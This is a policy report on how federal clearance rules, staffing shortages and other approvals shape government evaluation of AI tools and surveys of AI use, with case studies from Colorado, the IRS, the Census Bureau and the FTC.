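One of the most thorough tests of generative AI in a US benefits programme took place in Colorado. When someone claims unemployment benefits, a state official called an adjudicator decides whether they qualify. If the worker and the employer give different accounts, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions, which can add weeks to a claim. Stanford researchers worked with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department to build an assistant that suggests topics for these questions and drafts them.

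*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Eight adjudicators wrote questions for 200 past claims in which the worker had quit. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the assistant and two without, and each adjudicator used the assistant in alternate weeks. One adjudicator was promoted partway through and did not finish, which left 788 drafts. Six senior staff and quality reviewers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

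All eight adjudicators called the assistant useful and six said they would use it regularly, though only half thought it saved time. It saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Editing its text took up much of the time the adjudicators might have saved. The assistant lengthened the average questionnaire from 3.8 questions to 4.3, and the reviewers had no clear preference for drafts written with it.

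Without a control group, the state might have wrongly credited the AI with improving the questions. In 90 comparisons, reviewers preferred the AI's unedited drafts 54% of the time and the questions that adjudicators had originally sent 31% of the time, a difference that was not significant at the usual 5% level. But the reviewers also preferred the questions that the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. The improvement may have come from the trial itself, in which experienced people worked without a backlog and knew that researchers were studying them.

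The assistant may be more helpful to weaker adjudicators. Two of them said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with it. Two people are too few to settle the question, but the trial would be worth repeating with new recruits.

The trial is also weak evidence about current AI. Claims data could not leave the state's secure computing environment, so the researchers adapted a small open-weight model, LLaMA-3 8B, which is far less capable than the leading models of 2026. Privacy and security requirements therefore affected both which AI the state could test and how it ran the test.

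The Act probably did not apply. State adjudicators are outside the federal government, but only eight of them did the task and answered the questionnaire. The reviewers had a different task, and nobody sent the draft questions to claimants. If fifty adjudicators had taken part, the main issue would have been whether the Department of Labor was a sponsor. It was a partner in the project, but charitable funders supported the research.

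Magesh and colleagues attribute the small sample to Colorado's backlog of claims, which left few adjudicators to spare, and they do not mention clearance. Nothing in their account suggests that the organisers deliberately stayed below ten people, though that is possible.

In a more encouraging trial in Los Angeles, a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions about benefit rules improved their accuracy by an average of 40%, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. It helped most with the hardest cases. The evaluation combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot, and caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less as the pilot went on. A federal agency that commissioned the same study with ten or more caseworkers would probably need clearance.

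The Colorado adjudicators' enthusiasm shows how an agency that used only the fast track and the standard customer surveys could buy an assistant that everyone enjoys but that saves no time.

### Test calls to the IRS

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has been testing the accuracy of its telephone help line since 1988. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A 1978 audit found that about 87% of answers were correct. In 1987, GAO found that 38% were wrong or incomplete, but the two figures are not directly comparable because it had improved its questions and sampling in between.

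The IRS objected to parts of GAO's method and built its own system of test calls, in which callers ask tax questions whose answers the evaluators already know. GAO had checked the system by 1989 and found it reliable. In 2023 the IRS reported that 90.4% of its answers to tax law questions were correct.

The Act should not have hindered any of this, because the people answering the calls were federal employees doing their jobs, and because GAO's audits are exempt.

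In 1989 the IRS also tried two computer systems to help its staff answer callers. One replaced their paper reference books with a database, and the other, an "expert system", guided them through the questions to ask. Early results suggested that the expert system improved accuracy by 21%, but GAO pointed out that the IRS had not checked whether staff had used the system properly, or at all. OMB, which critics blame for delaying evaluations, refused to keep funding the experiment until the IRS did further testing.

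The same method works for chatbots, with less effort. *Evaluation as Due Process* gives an example from Indiana, whose unemployment chatbot offers personalised answers about eligibility. When someone entered earnings of $7,000 in the relevant period, including $3,000 in one quarter, the chatbot wrongly told them that they met the first two requirements. Finding that error took one question and required no clearance. An agency could write several hundred such questions for the food assistance chatbot, in the words applicants tend to use, and check every answer, but this would not show whether applicants understood the answers.

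Test calls would be harder to arrange for benefits that states administer. The Department of Labor and USDA have no comparable system for the unemployment and food assistance help lines. If either department asked staff in ten or more states the same test questions, it would probably need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Independent researchers, who did not need clearance, made 2,000 calls to government offices in 2021 and found that fewer than 40% of calls to unemployment agencies reached a person.

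The Act may therefore discourage federal departments from copying the IRS. But *Evaluation as Due Process* attributes the IRS system largely to close scrutiny by Congress, statutory support and capable staff. The state help lines have had less of that kind of attention.

### Evaluation plans that leave out AI

The Evidence Act of 2018 requires large agencies to list the questions they most need to answer about their programmes and to publish plans for studies to answer them. Ho and colleagues found almost no mention of AI in these plans. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 "rights-impacting" AI systems in 2024, including facial recognition, algorithms for screening travellers and translation tools for officers to use in high-stakes conversations. The department's 2025 evaluation plan includes none of them and does not contain the term "AI".

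The most recent plans they found from seven other agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the Departments of Justice, Labor and Agriculture, do not mention evaluating AI either. The Department of Veterans Affairs does plan to study how widely its services have adopted digital health technologies, including AI, but with interviews and past data instead of an experiment.

These plans are an imperfect guide to what agencies do. They cover only studies that an agency considers significant, and an agency may test an AI system without listing it. The Department of Labor's 2026 plan does not mention AI, even though the department helped set up the Colorado trial. Homeland Security seems to have published its 2025 plan in March 2024, before the inventory that labelled the 26 systems.

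Even so, the omissions are hard to blame on clearance. Many of the most useful studies would need no answers from the public. Homeland Security uses its Automated Targeting System to pick out travellers and cargo that may be a threat. In a business case that Ho and colleagues examined, the department reported exceeding its targets for measures such as uptime, drugs seized and travellers stopped before departure, but gave no figure for accuracy or false alarms. The department could use its own inspection records to estimate how often the system flags harmless cargo.

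An audit published in September 2026 suggests a similar problem at the IRS. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury's tax inspector general examined five AI uses and found no testing documents for four of them. IRS managers said they had checked the data but had not prioritised documenting or standardising the checks. The sample is small, and the IRS may have run tests without documenting them. But the Act had no bearing on the missing documents, because they concerned the agency's own data and procedures.

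State governments provide another comparison because they don't need clearance for tests they run on their own behalf. Many have adopted AI quickly with little evaluation. In 2013 Michigan introduced a model to detect fraudulent unemployment claims, which led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people. Wisconsin worked with Google on a model to clear a backlog of 770,000 claims during the pandemic. State auditors found that the responsible department had tested the model at the start but lacked proper procedures for monitoring its accuracy afterwards. Projected weekly error rates ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%, according to *Evaluation as Due Process*. The department rejected the auditors' call for continued testing.

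The comparison suggests that abolishing clearance would not by itself lead agencies to test their AI. It is not exact, since states often have smaller budgets and fewer technical staff than federal departments.

However, officials who expect a nine-month wait may never propose a study, so its absence from a plan could be due to the delay that critics of the Act describe. Ho and colleagues also note a conflict between the Act and the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which requires agencies to set goals and measure their results. Agencies needed new data to do this, but they were under pressure from the Paperwork Reduction Act to limit what they asked for. That observation comes from a 1998 article about federal programmes in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. The conflict also cannot explain why agencies leave out studies they could do with their own records.

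### Other approvals a study may need

Clearance is one of several approvals that an AI study may need, and some of the others also apply to studies the Act doesn't cover. The times below are legal minimums where the law sets one. The others are rough estimates, and actual times vary widely between agencies.

| Approval | What triggers it | Usual time | Alongside clearance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act notice | The agency will look people up in its records by name or another identifier, and no existing notice covers those records | About 60 days, plus drafting | Yes |
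| Privacy impact assessment | New technology handles information that identifies people, or the agency collects such information electronically from ten or more of them | Weeks to a few months | Yes, even in the same package |
| Ethics review | Research on people is meant to produce general knowledge | Days if exempt; one or two months for a full committee | Yes, but changes may need a second review |
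| Security authorisation | A new system or cloud service will handle government information | Weeks to more than a year | Yes, but the agency must have it before using real data |
| Advisory committee charter | A group with outside members will give the agency joint advice | Several months | Yes, but few studies need one |

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires an agency to publish a notice for any "system of records", meaning a group of records it looks up by person. OMB and Congress normally get 30 days to review the notice for a new system before publication, and the public then gets 30 days to comment on how the agency may share the records. An agency running the chatbot trial would not need a notice if it stored conversations without any way of looking them up by person. It would need one to find each participant's conversation later and compare it with their benefit claim, unless an existing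 notice for the programme already covered this.

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires privacy impact assessments, which explain what personal information a system collects, why, and how the agency will protect it. For new electronic collections, the law uses the same ten-person threshold as the Paperwork Reduction Act, so a survey that needs clearance will often need an assessment too. Assessments don't require a public comment period. OMB allows agencies to submit the assessment with the clearance request, and an agency that has already assessed its chatbot may only have to update that assessment.

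The ethics rules are called the Common Rule because many federal departments share them. They cover research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge. A test meant only to fix one chatbot's confusing answers may not count, but a randomised trial that the agency hopes to publish probably will. The chatbot trial might well be exempt, as are many low-risk surveys and some federal studies of public benefit programmes. The department must publicly list an exempt benefit programme study before it begins.

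Ethics review can run at the same time as clearance, but a change made for one can affect the other. If OMB asks for a new question about immigration status, the ethics committee may have to consider whether it puts participants at risk, and if the committee removes a question, the agency may have to explain the change to OMB. An agency can make this back-and-forth less likely by showing both reviewers an early draft.

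Security authorisation is the approval most likely to take longer than clearance. Before a federal system starts operating, a senior official must formally accept its security risks. Cloud services usually go through FedRAMP, a government-wide programme that has often taken a year or more, though it began a faster process in 2025. Authorisation may take only a few weeks for a chatbot that runs on a service the agency already uses, but many months for a new vendor's model. The same waits apply to staff pilots that don't need clearance.

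The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 seldom affects user tests, because it covers groups that give joint advice, and testers usually speak only for themselves. It could apply if an agency asked a panel of welfare lawyers and former applicants to agree on whether the chatbot should stay in use. The agency would have to consult the General Services Administration, announce the committee and file a charter, and then give 15 days' notice of each meeting. The agency could instead ask the panellists to rate the chatbot individually. But if ten or more panellists from outside government rated the same answers, the agency might need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

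Whether agencies seek these approvals together or one at a time can matter as much as how long each takes. Suppose clearance for the chatbot trial takes 270 days, a privacy notice takes 100 including drafting, and ethics review takes 45. An agency that starts all three together waits 270 days, while one that completes them one at a time waits 415. If Congress exempted the trial from the Act, the first agency would still wait 100 days for the privacy notice, so it would save 170 days.

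OMB clearance may be the shortest wait for a study on the fast track, which takes about a week. An agency that used the fast track for the chatbot could have OMB's approval three months before its privacy notice was ready.

### Shortages of staff, money and data

Approval becomes an issue only after someone has designed a study, which takes staff and money. Ho and colleagues report that the Department of the Treasury, which includes the IRS, has more than 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluators. The department had asked for money for a central team to coordinate its evaluation work but did not get it. The commission whose work led to the Evidence Act had recommended letting agencies spend a small share of their programme budgets on evaluation, but Congress left that out and told agencies to rely on their existing procedures.

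For about a decade, agencies short of evaluators could turn to the Office of Evaluation Sciences at the General Services Administration. It designed experiments for other agencies and completed more than 120 evaluations from 2015, specialising in studies that used records agencies already held. The Act affects this kind of evaluation least, because it asks the public few new questions and so avoids much of the need for clearance. The office no longer exists under the second Trump administration.

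Staffing has also fallen more widely. *The Federal Evidence Workforce Since the Evidence Act Became Law* (Hart, 2026) counted federal employees in 97 occupations that help produce or use evidence. Their number fell from 565,021 in January 2025 to 471,293 in August 2026, a drop of 16.6%, compared with 12.1% for the whole government. The count is very broad, and federal data do not identify evaluators separately, so evaluation teams may have shrunk by a larger or smaller percentage.

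Cuts at some research offices seem to have been much deeper. In *The System for Using Evidence to Improve Federal Programs Has Been Gutted*, LS (2026), a former head of an evaluation office at the Department of Health and Human Services, writes that the Department of Education's research arm lost 90% of its staff and that another research office at Health and Human Services lost an estimated 60%. LS's own office was dismantled, so this is not a neutral account. LS also observes that research required by statute often survived, while research that was merely allowed often did not. Exempting AI studies from clearance would put them in the second group, because it wouldn't require anyone to do them.

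Federal agencies are also poorly set up to plan evaluations. Hart, Stefanik and colleagues (2026), in *State of the Evidence Act in 2026*, checked 24 large agencies in October against five of the Evidence Act's basic requirements, such as having an evaluation policy. None met all five. Only ten had a current learning agenda or evidence plan, and 12 of the 72 senior posts for data, evaluation and statistics were vacant. An agency could meet all five requirements and still evaluate badly, but one with no current plan and no evaluation officer is unlikely to be running many rigorous AI trials.

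Agencies can lack data as well as staff. Ho and colleagues suggest that many agencies may be held back by a lack of linked records and consistent definitions of outcomes, not a lack of legal authority. To learn whether the chatbot's mistakes caused people to lose benefits, an agency would have to link chatbot conversations to later decisions on the same people's claims. States make those decisions and hold the records. The agency would probably need clearance to ask ten or more states for the same data, so the Act can worsen the data shortage even when nobody plans to question applicants.

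Finally, a vendor's contract may restrict what the agency can test or whom it can tell about the results. Federal agencies have more protection here than private buyers. Standard purchasing terms let the government inspect and test what it buys, and OMB's 2025 memorandum on buying AI bars terms that stop an agency from disclosing a vendor's test results internally. It is less clear whether "internally" covers an outside evaluator the agency has hired. Ho and colleagues want OMB to confirm that it does, and to bar vendors from enforcing clauses that forbid testing of AI that affects people's rights or safety.

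### Which constraint binds first

At a typical agency, the first constraint is probably that nobody has both the time and the responsibility to design a study. Homeland Security would not need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act to produce its missing false-alarm figures, nor would the IRS need it to document its tests.

In a 2025 survey by the consultancy ICF, which Ho and colleagues cite, 41% of agencies were running small AI pilots, but only 8% were seeing results from mature programmes. A pilot can show that a tool runs and that staff like it, but showing whether the tool helps takes a comparison group and several weeks of experienced people's time, as it did in Colorado.

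It is harder to tell a shortage of staff from a lack of interest. Treasury has few evaluators partly because it did not get the money for more, and IRS managers said that documenting their checks had not been a priority. An agency that expects an embarrassing result may also be content not to test. More money would ease the staff shortage but might not make agencies more willing to test.

Clearance is the main source of delay for a smaller group of agencies that have a team, a budget and a question only the public can answer. If their AI system already has security authorisation, the ordinary clearance process is likely to take longer than any other approval. A generic clearance can remove most of that wait, but someone has to apply for it months in advance, which is difficult for an office with no evaluator.

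Staff shortages also make clearance a heavier burden. An evaluator who spends three weeks on a supporting statement uses about 6% of a working year, and a department with four evaluators has to take that time from other studies. Such a department may reasonably choose projects that need no clearance, even if they are less informative. If agencies rebuilt their evaluation teams and the Act stayed the same, clearance would more often be the first thing to delay a study, because more agencies would have studies ready to submit.

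## Surveys on AI use and information demands on AI companies

Unlike many agencies, the Census Bureau has the staff and money for evaluation, and it already runs a large business survey that OMB has cleared. Its questions about AI are therefore a good test of how much clearance slows an agency that is otherwise ready to ask them.

### AI questions for businesses

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups. Every two weeks the bureau sends one group a short voluntary questionnaire on topics such as revenue, staffing and prices, and it expects about 26,500 replies each time. In its request to renew the survey, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025), the bureau estimates the burden at up to 132,500 hours a year, about 220 times that of the chatbot trial.

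The bureau added its first AI questions quickly. It published a 30-day notice on 26 July 2023 and planned to start the revised survey 47 days later, on 11 September, according to the Census Bureau's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023). It relied on a 60-day comment period from November 2021 instead of opening a new one. The notice did not mention AI, only a plan to add questions on emerging issues. A longer set of AI questions, the AI supplement, ran from December 2023 to February 2024, and the Census Bureau (2024) released the results on 28 March, about eight months after the notice.

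The bureau also plans to publish only the 30-day notice for later substantive changes to this survey. It told OMB early on that the survey would expand in stages, which is probably why OMB accepts the shorter process.

The second AI supplement took much longer. It asked about generative AI, the tasks workers use it for, and functions such as marketing and customer service. The dates below come from the Census Bureau (2025), its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) and its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026).

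| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First notice, for renewal of the whole survey | 18 December 2024 | |
| Second notice | 31 March 2025 | 103 |
| OMB's approval | 29 May 2025 | 59 |
| Start of the AI supplement | 17 November 2025 | 172 |
| End of the AI supplement | 8 February 2026 | 83 |
| Release of the results | 7 May 2026 | 88 |

Approval took 162 days from the first notice, slightly longer than the four or five months that Mechanick estimates for the two comment periods. The bureau received no comments on the first notice. It had to renew the whole survey anyway, so it would have gone through this process even if the survey had no questions on AI.

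OMB also held up a small test of the new questions. The Census Bureau wanted to interview up to 30 businesses to find out whether they understood the draft. The interviews would take a total of 27 hours of respondents' time. The bureau's *Generic Information Collection Request* shows that it planned them for January to March 2025 under an existing generic clearance, a route that normally takes about ten business days. In late February, the request was still "on hold" at OMB. The bureau gave no reason, though a new administration had taken office in January. It finished the interviews on 20 June, nearly three months late.

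This is a documented case of clearance delaying federal work on AI, although the work was a survey and not a test of a model. The delay probably had little effect on when the results came out. Even while the test was on hold, the bureau planned to start the supplement on 6 October, and it finished testing well before then. The supplement started six weeks later than planned. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November is one likely reason, but the bureau's request to OMB that summer already gave December as the collection date, so the start may have been postponed before the shutdown.

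The bureau also broadened its main AI question in November 2025. It had asked whether businesses used AI in "producing goods or services", which left out uses such as drafting emails, and it now asks about AI in any business function. Clearance does not seem to explain why this took two years, since in February 2025 the bureau still planned to keep the old wording.

### What the surveys show

Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of US businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. A dashboard by Poleg with data to 9 August shows a similar gap between small and large firms.

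Other surveys give much higher figures. In a September talk, the Richmond Fed (2026) cited a household survey estimate that about 43% of workers use generative AI. In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), two-thirds of Texas firms said they used AI. These surveys count different things. Most US businesses are very small, so a survey that gives each business equal weight will usually find less AI use than one that counts workers, many of whom work for large companies.

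The Dallas Fed is a regional bank, legally separate from the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, and the Act probably does not cover its own surveys. It surveyed executives between 12 and 20 May and published the results on 26 May, but only 313 executives in one state took part. The Census Bureau gets about 85 times as many responses every two weeks and can break them down by state and industry.

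None of these figures measure whether AI works. A company that uses a chatbot to answer customers counts as an AI user even if the chatbot's answers are wrong. The second Census supplement also covers changes to tasks and staffing, but it still relies on what managers report.

### Questions for workers and households

The Bureau of Labor Statistics is moving more slowly on AI questions for its American Time Use Survey, in which people record how they spent the previous day. Although the survey has run for more than twenty years, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) is treating the AI questions as a new collection, so it opened a 60-day comment period on 10 July 2026. It plans to ask the questions for two years from January 2027, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). That start date would come nearly six months after the first notice,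 compared with 47 days for the first Census questions. A standing survey can therefore change quickly only if its existing clearance leaves room for new questions.

Nine senators from both parties wrote a letter urging the statistical agencies to collect better data on AI and jobs, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). The foundation, a think tank, wants questions about AI included in a long-term study of young people that starts in 2027. It warns that time is short because the agencies are already designing and testing the questionnaire.

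The senators also suggested asking employers about the occupations and pay of people they hire and lose. The foundation would instead avoid a new survey by adding occupations and hours to the wage records that employers already send to state unemployment agencies. That would cover far more workers with less extra paperwork, but it would probably still need clearance if a federal agency required the new fields from ten or more states. The foundation also cautions that, even with better surveys, AI's effects on employment would still be hard to separate from other causes of change.

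The proposed AI DATA Act would authorise and update several existing labour surveys, including the time use survey, to track AI, according to the Office of Senator Kelly (2026). Authorising a survey does not in itself exempt it from clearance, but a clear instruction from Congress would make it easier for an agency to show OMB that it needs the answers.

### Compulsory questions to AI companies

Surveys of users cannot show what developers know about their own systems. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand that information. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It can publish what it learns, except for trade secrets and other confidential material.

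In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies about companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant. SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025) lists the seven as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC wanted to know, among other things, what these companies had done to evaluate the safety of their chatbots. Each study had fewer than ten recipients, and the studies were more than twelve months apart, so their recipients would not count together even if some questions were the same.

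An agency that sends questions to fewer than ten companies may still be subject to the Act. OMB's regulation also counts a company's separately incorporated subsidiaries if the company can reasonably be expected to forward the questions to them, and the Department of Energy repeats this rule in its own directives. Alphabet and Meta have many subsidiaries, so the chatbot study might legally have had more than seven respondents.

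OMB also presumes that questions to "all or a substantial majority of an industry" involve ten or more persons. Whether the presumption applies depends on how one defines the industry. Dozens of small companies offer companion chatbots, so the FTC could argue that seven companies are a minority. A recipient could reply that the seven serve most users of such chatbots. The case for the presumption may be stronger for the 2024 study, since very few companies have billion-dollar partnerships of that kind. No published ruling appears to apply the presumption to either study.

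A company that wanted to resist an order could argue that the order needed an OMB control number, and use the Act's protection against penalties as its defence. ACUS found that such defences have almost always failed. The only two exceptions it found involved people prosecuted for mining on federal land without filing a plan.

### Investigating one company or studying an industry

The FTC needs no clearance to investigate a specific company. If it suspected that one chatbot developer was misleading parents, it could demand the developer's test results straight away. Antitrust investigations that use compulsory legal demands have their own exemption. But the Act covers general investigations of a category of companies, such as an industry.

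An agency could in theory open ten separate investigations instead of one study, but it would need a reason to investigate each company and might get less candid answers. In a note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Market Studies* (2008), the US competition agencies said they typically do not base enforcement on studies, and that this separation had probably made companies more willing to provide information.

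The FTC can overrule OMB only after OMB has rejected a collection, so this power does not shorten the process. The FTC must explain its reasons, and OMB must then issue a control number. The power may also have become harder to use since February 2025, when President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit to closer White House supervision, because commissioners who defied OMB would be taking a political risk.

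### Whether the threshold limits the FTC's studies

Larger FTC studies have gone through clearance. The FTC (2000) invited comments on its questions to drug companies about generic competition before submitting them to OMB. It also sought clearance for orders to food companies about marketing to children (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, 2010). A study of companies that make money by asserting patents ran from 2013 to 2016. It went through two comment periods, and the FTC changed its questions after the first, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *The FTC's 6(b) Study Authority*.

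More recent studies of technology companies have tended to stay just under the limit. A 2020 study of past acquisitions went to five companies, according to the International Competition Network's *Market Studies Information Store* (2020). The FTC's study of social media and video companies later that year and its 2021 study of supply chains each went to nine. No AI study appears among the newest FTC collections listed by OMB.report, a website that republishes clearance records.

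Two studies with exactly nine recipients are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the threshold has probably influenced how the FTC designs some of its studies. The evidence is weaker for the AI studies, which had five and seven recipients. The FTC could have added four companies to the first and two to the second without needing clearance. It may have chosen the companies that mattered most, or only as many as its staff could handle.

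The FTC has other reasons to keep studies small. In the 1970s it asked about 460 large manufacturers and distributors for detailed financial data on each line of business. More than 100 companies sued to stop it, and the litigation lasted until 1978. The FTC eventually ended the programme without publishing a report.

A small study of AI can still reveal a lot because a few companies serve most users. It is most likely to miss start-ups, which may do less safety testing than Alphabet or OpenAI. To include twenty start-ups in the chatbot study, the FTC would have needed clearance, which would probably have delayed the study by months. A six-month delay could have made the study too late to help some of the children the FTC wanted to protect, because the use of a popular app can change a lot in that time.

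To avoid repeated waits, the FTC has asked for a generic clearance for its voluntary consumer surveys. Sullivan (2025), in a comment published by George Washington University, supported the idea because clearing each survey separately could delay data on an urgent problem. The comment concerned fraud and similar practices, not AI. A generic clearance would be harder to justify for compulsory orders to AI companies, because they impose more work on respondents and are more likely to cause disputes.

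### The 2024 proposal for reports from developers

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to it every quarter. The rule would have covered any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or planned to within six months, and owners of very large computing clusters. Companies would have had to describe their training plans, their security and the results of their red-teaming, including tests of whether a model could help people make biological weapons.

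The department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents, according to the Federal Register (2024). It thought between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds. If 15 did, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours per quarterly report. The total is roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees, a small cost for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

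The rule would have needed clearance even if it had applied to only three companies, because OMB treats any reporting requirement in a general rule as involving ten or more persons. The department planned to use an existing generic clearance for surveys of industries that matter to national security instead of requesting a new one, and judged that the extra 5,000 hours would fit within it.

Commerce had already surveyed AI companies quickly. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered it to collect this information, and 88 days later, on 26 January 2024, it sent developers a mandatory survey. It probably used the same generic clearance, though it did not specify this in its notice about the proposed rule.

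The proposal's timetable would have raised a smaller problem. OMB generally opposes requiring reports more often than quarterly or written answers in less than 30 days, unless the agency can justify it. The proposal stayed within both limits for its main reports and questions, but it gave companies only 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven to answer follow-up questions. Commerce could have argued that follow-ups to individual companies were not identical questions, or that security required a faster reply.

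The proposal relied on Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. No final rule appears to have followed. The change of president therefore seems to have ended the plan, and the Paperwork Reduction Act had little to do with it.

### Asking without clearance

Agencies can learn some of the same things through open requests for comment. In January 2026 CAISI asked developers, companies that use AI agents, security researchers and others how to measure and improve the agents' security. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that CAISI wanted concrete examples and case studies, and accepted comments until 9 March. CAISI could publish the request without going through either of the Act's comment periods.

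Such a request is useful for finding risks and methods that an agency has not thought of, but it cannot show how common a problem is. If forty companies describe attacks on their agents, CAISI will not know whether those companies are typical, or how many others had similar attacks and did not report them. Developers may also prefer to write about their successful defences rather than failures that would worry customers.

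Research agreements can give an agency more detailed evidence, because a company may provide its model or data as well as its opinion. In May 2026 NIST (2026) again invited organisations to join its AI consortium, which had more than 280 members under its previous name. Members normally sign a research and development agreement, and applicants must describe the expertise, products, data or models they can contribute. If NIST has access to a model, it can run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's account of testing.

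But companies choose whether to sign and can negotiate what they share. The agreements also do not exempt NIST from the Act. If NIST asked every member to complete the same questionnaire about safety incidents, it would probably need clearance. It could avoid this by tailoring its questions to each developer's model, but the answers would then be harder to compare.

The same reasoning applies to voluntary safety commitments. If six leading developers promised to send a federal agency identical reports, they would be too few to meet the ten-person threshold, but they might well be a substantial majority of the companies that build the most advanced models, so the presumption about industries could apply. If each developer published its own report without an agency asking for specific contents, the Act would not apply.

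The Act also applies when an agency requires companies to publish information instead of sending it in. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the Act did not cover requirements to disclose information to third parties or the public, but Congress reversed that in 1995, according to ACUS. A federal rule that made all leading developers publish their red-teaming results would therefore need OMB clearance. A state can impose such a rule without it. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Federal agencies can read the published plans without asking anyone for information.

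## What review achieves and what delay costs

Critics of the Act argue that clearance delays research far more often than it improves the research, but they disagree about how much of the system is worth keeping. Stuart Buck of the Good Science Project doubts that review has any net benefit, while Mechanick thinks it is very valuable for a small minority of collections. Bain and Pahlka focus on the damage to user tests, and Meyers on the difficulty of revising a plan after filing it. Almost all the evidence on both sides concerns ordinary forms and surveys, so applying it to AI evaluation is an inference.

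### How often the public comments

The best measurement of how often the public comments on 60-day notices is more than twenty years old. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2005) randomly sampled 343 of the 8,211 collections that had OMB's approval in May 2004. It estimated that only 7% of the notices had received any comments. Shapiro's 2012 study found a similar rate, 8.7%.

People are somewhat more likely to comment on more burdensome collections. According to figures Buck cites, they commented on 7% of requests that would take less than 10,000 hours of the public's time and on 16% of the most burdensome ones. The chatbot trial, at 600 hours, would fall in the first group. The examples closest to AI fit this pattern. NIST's generic clearance for decision science drew no comments, and neither did the first notice for the Census Bureau's latest renewal of its business survey.

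These rates measure how often people comment, not how useful their comments are. Mechanick accepts that social scientists' comments on statistical surveys may be particularly valuable, and the FTC changed its questions about patents after its first comment period. Experts might also have useful comments on a rigorous AI trial, if they saw the notice.

The Act also tells agencies to "otherwise consult" the public, but GAO found that they did so for only 37% of collections. OMB and several agencies replied that the law did not require this for every collection. Some agencies that consulted people directly found it worthwhile. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, told GAO that patient focus groups and survey experts had given them valuable information for a satisfaction survey. The chatbot's designers would probably learn more by showing their questionnaire to a few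 applicants and a statistician than by waiting 60 days for comments.

### How often review changes anything

Shapiro roughly estimated, from public statistics and interviews, that OMB improves a few hundred of the few thousand collections it reviews each year. His article in The Regulatory Review's *Improving How Agencies Collect Information* reports that nearly two-thirds of requests were to extend collections OIRA had already approved, and that OIRA approved 92% of those without change, which helps explain the low number. At about 4,000 requests a year, only about 200 extensions would have changed.

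But these averages are a poor guide to AI trials. Shapiro found that OIRA pays much more attention to collections that are new, raise statistical issues or have significant policy implications, and that many of these benefit greatly. The 1,200-person trial would be new and raise statistical issues, and its results might decide whether the agency keeps the chatbot. OIRA is therefore much more likely to improve it than a typical request, though nobody has measured the difference.

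Agencies' own reviews looked weak when GAO examined 12 collections at four agencies. Each agency's chief information officer had to certify, with support, that a collection met the Act's standards. That support was missing or incomplete for 66 of 101 certifications. In 11 of the 12 cases, nothing supported the claim that the questions were in plain language. None of the 12 reviews reduced the burden on the public, and the Department of Labor reported that its reviews of 175 proposals over nearly two years had not reduced it either.

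Meanwhile, a special IRS office chose a few forms each year that had already been through clearance and studied them in depth with taxpayers and other users. The IRS reported that this had saved the public more than 200 million hours since 2002, a figure GAO did not verify. OMB objected that GAO had not shown that any of the poorly documented collections was useless or too burdensome. That objection is fair, but the IRS's experience suggests that working closely with users finds problems that a review of documents misses.

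The direct cost of clearance is modest. In 2012 Shapiro estimated that staff time and publication fees cost $7 million to $10 million a year, or roughly $2,000 per request. Mechanick believes that delay costs far more but acknowledges that its cost is hard to quantify. So there is no empirical evidence that the costs of review exceed its benefits or, as Buck complains, that the benefits exceed the costs.

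### Studies delayed or abandoned

The evidence that agencies drop studies comes mostly from officials' statements, including some from OMB, which has little reason to exaggerate the problem. According to GAO's *Administrative Burden* (2025), OMB has said that the time clearance takes can sometimes deter agencies from collecting information about the burdens their programmes impose. GAO also reported in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, that some people saw the Act as a barrier to improving customer experience. Even so, GAO's *Federal Customer Experience* (2024) records that 27 of the government's 38 "High Impact Service Providers" had reported customer feedback data.

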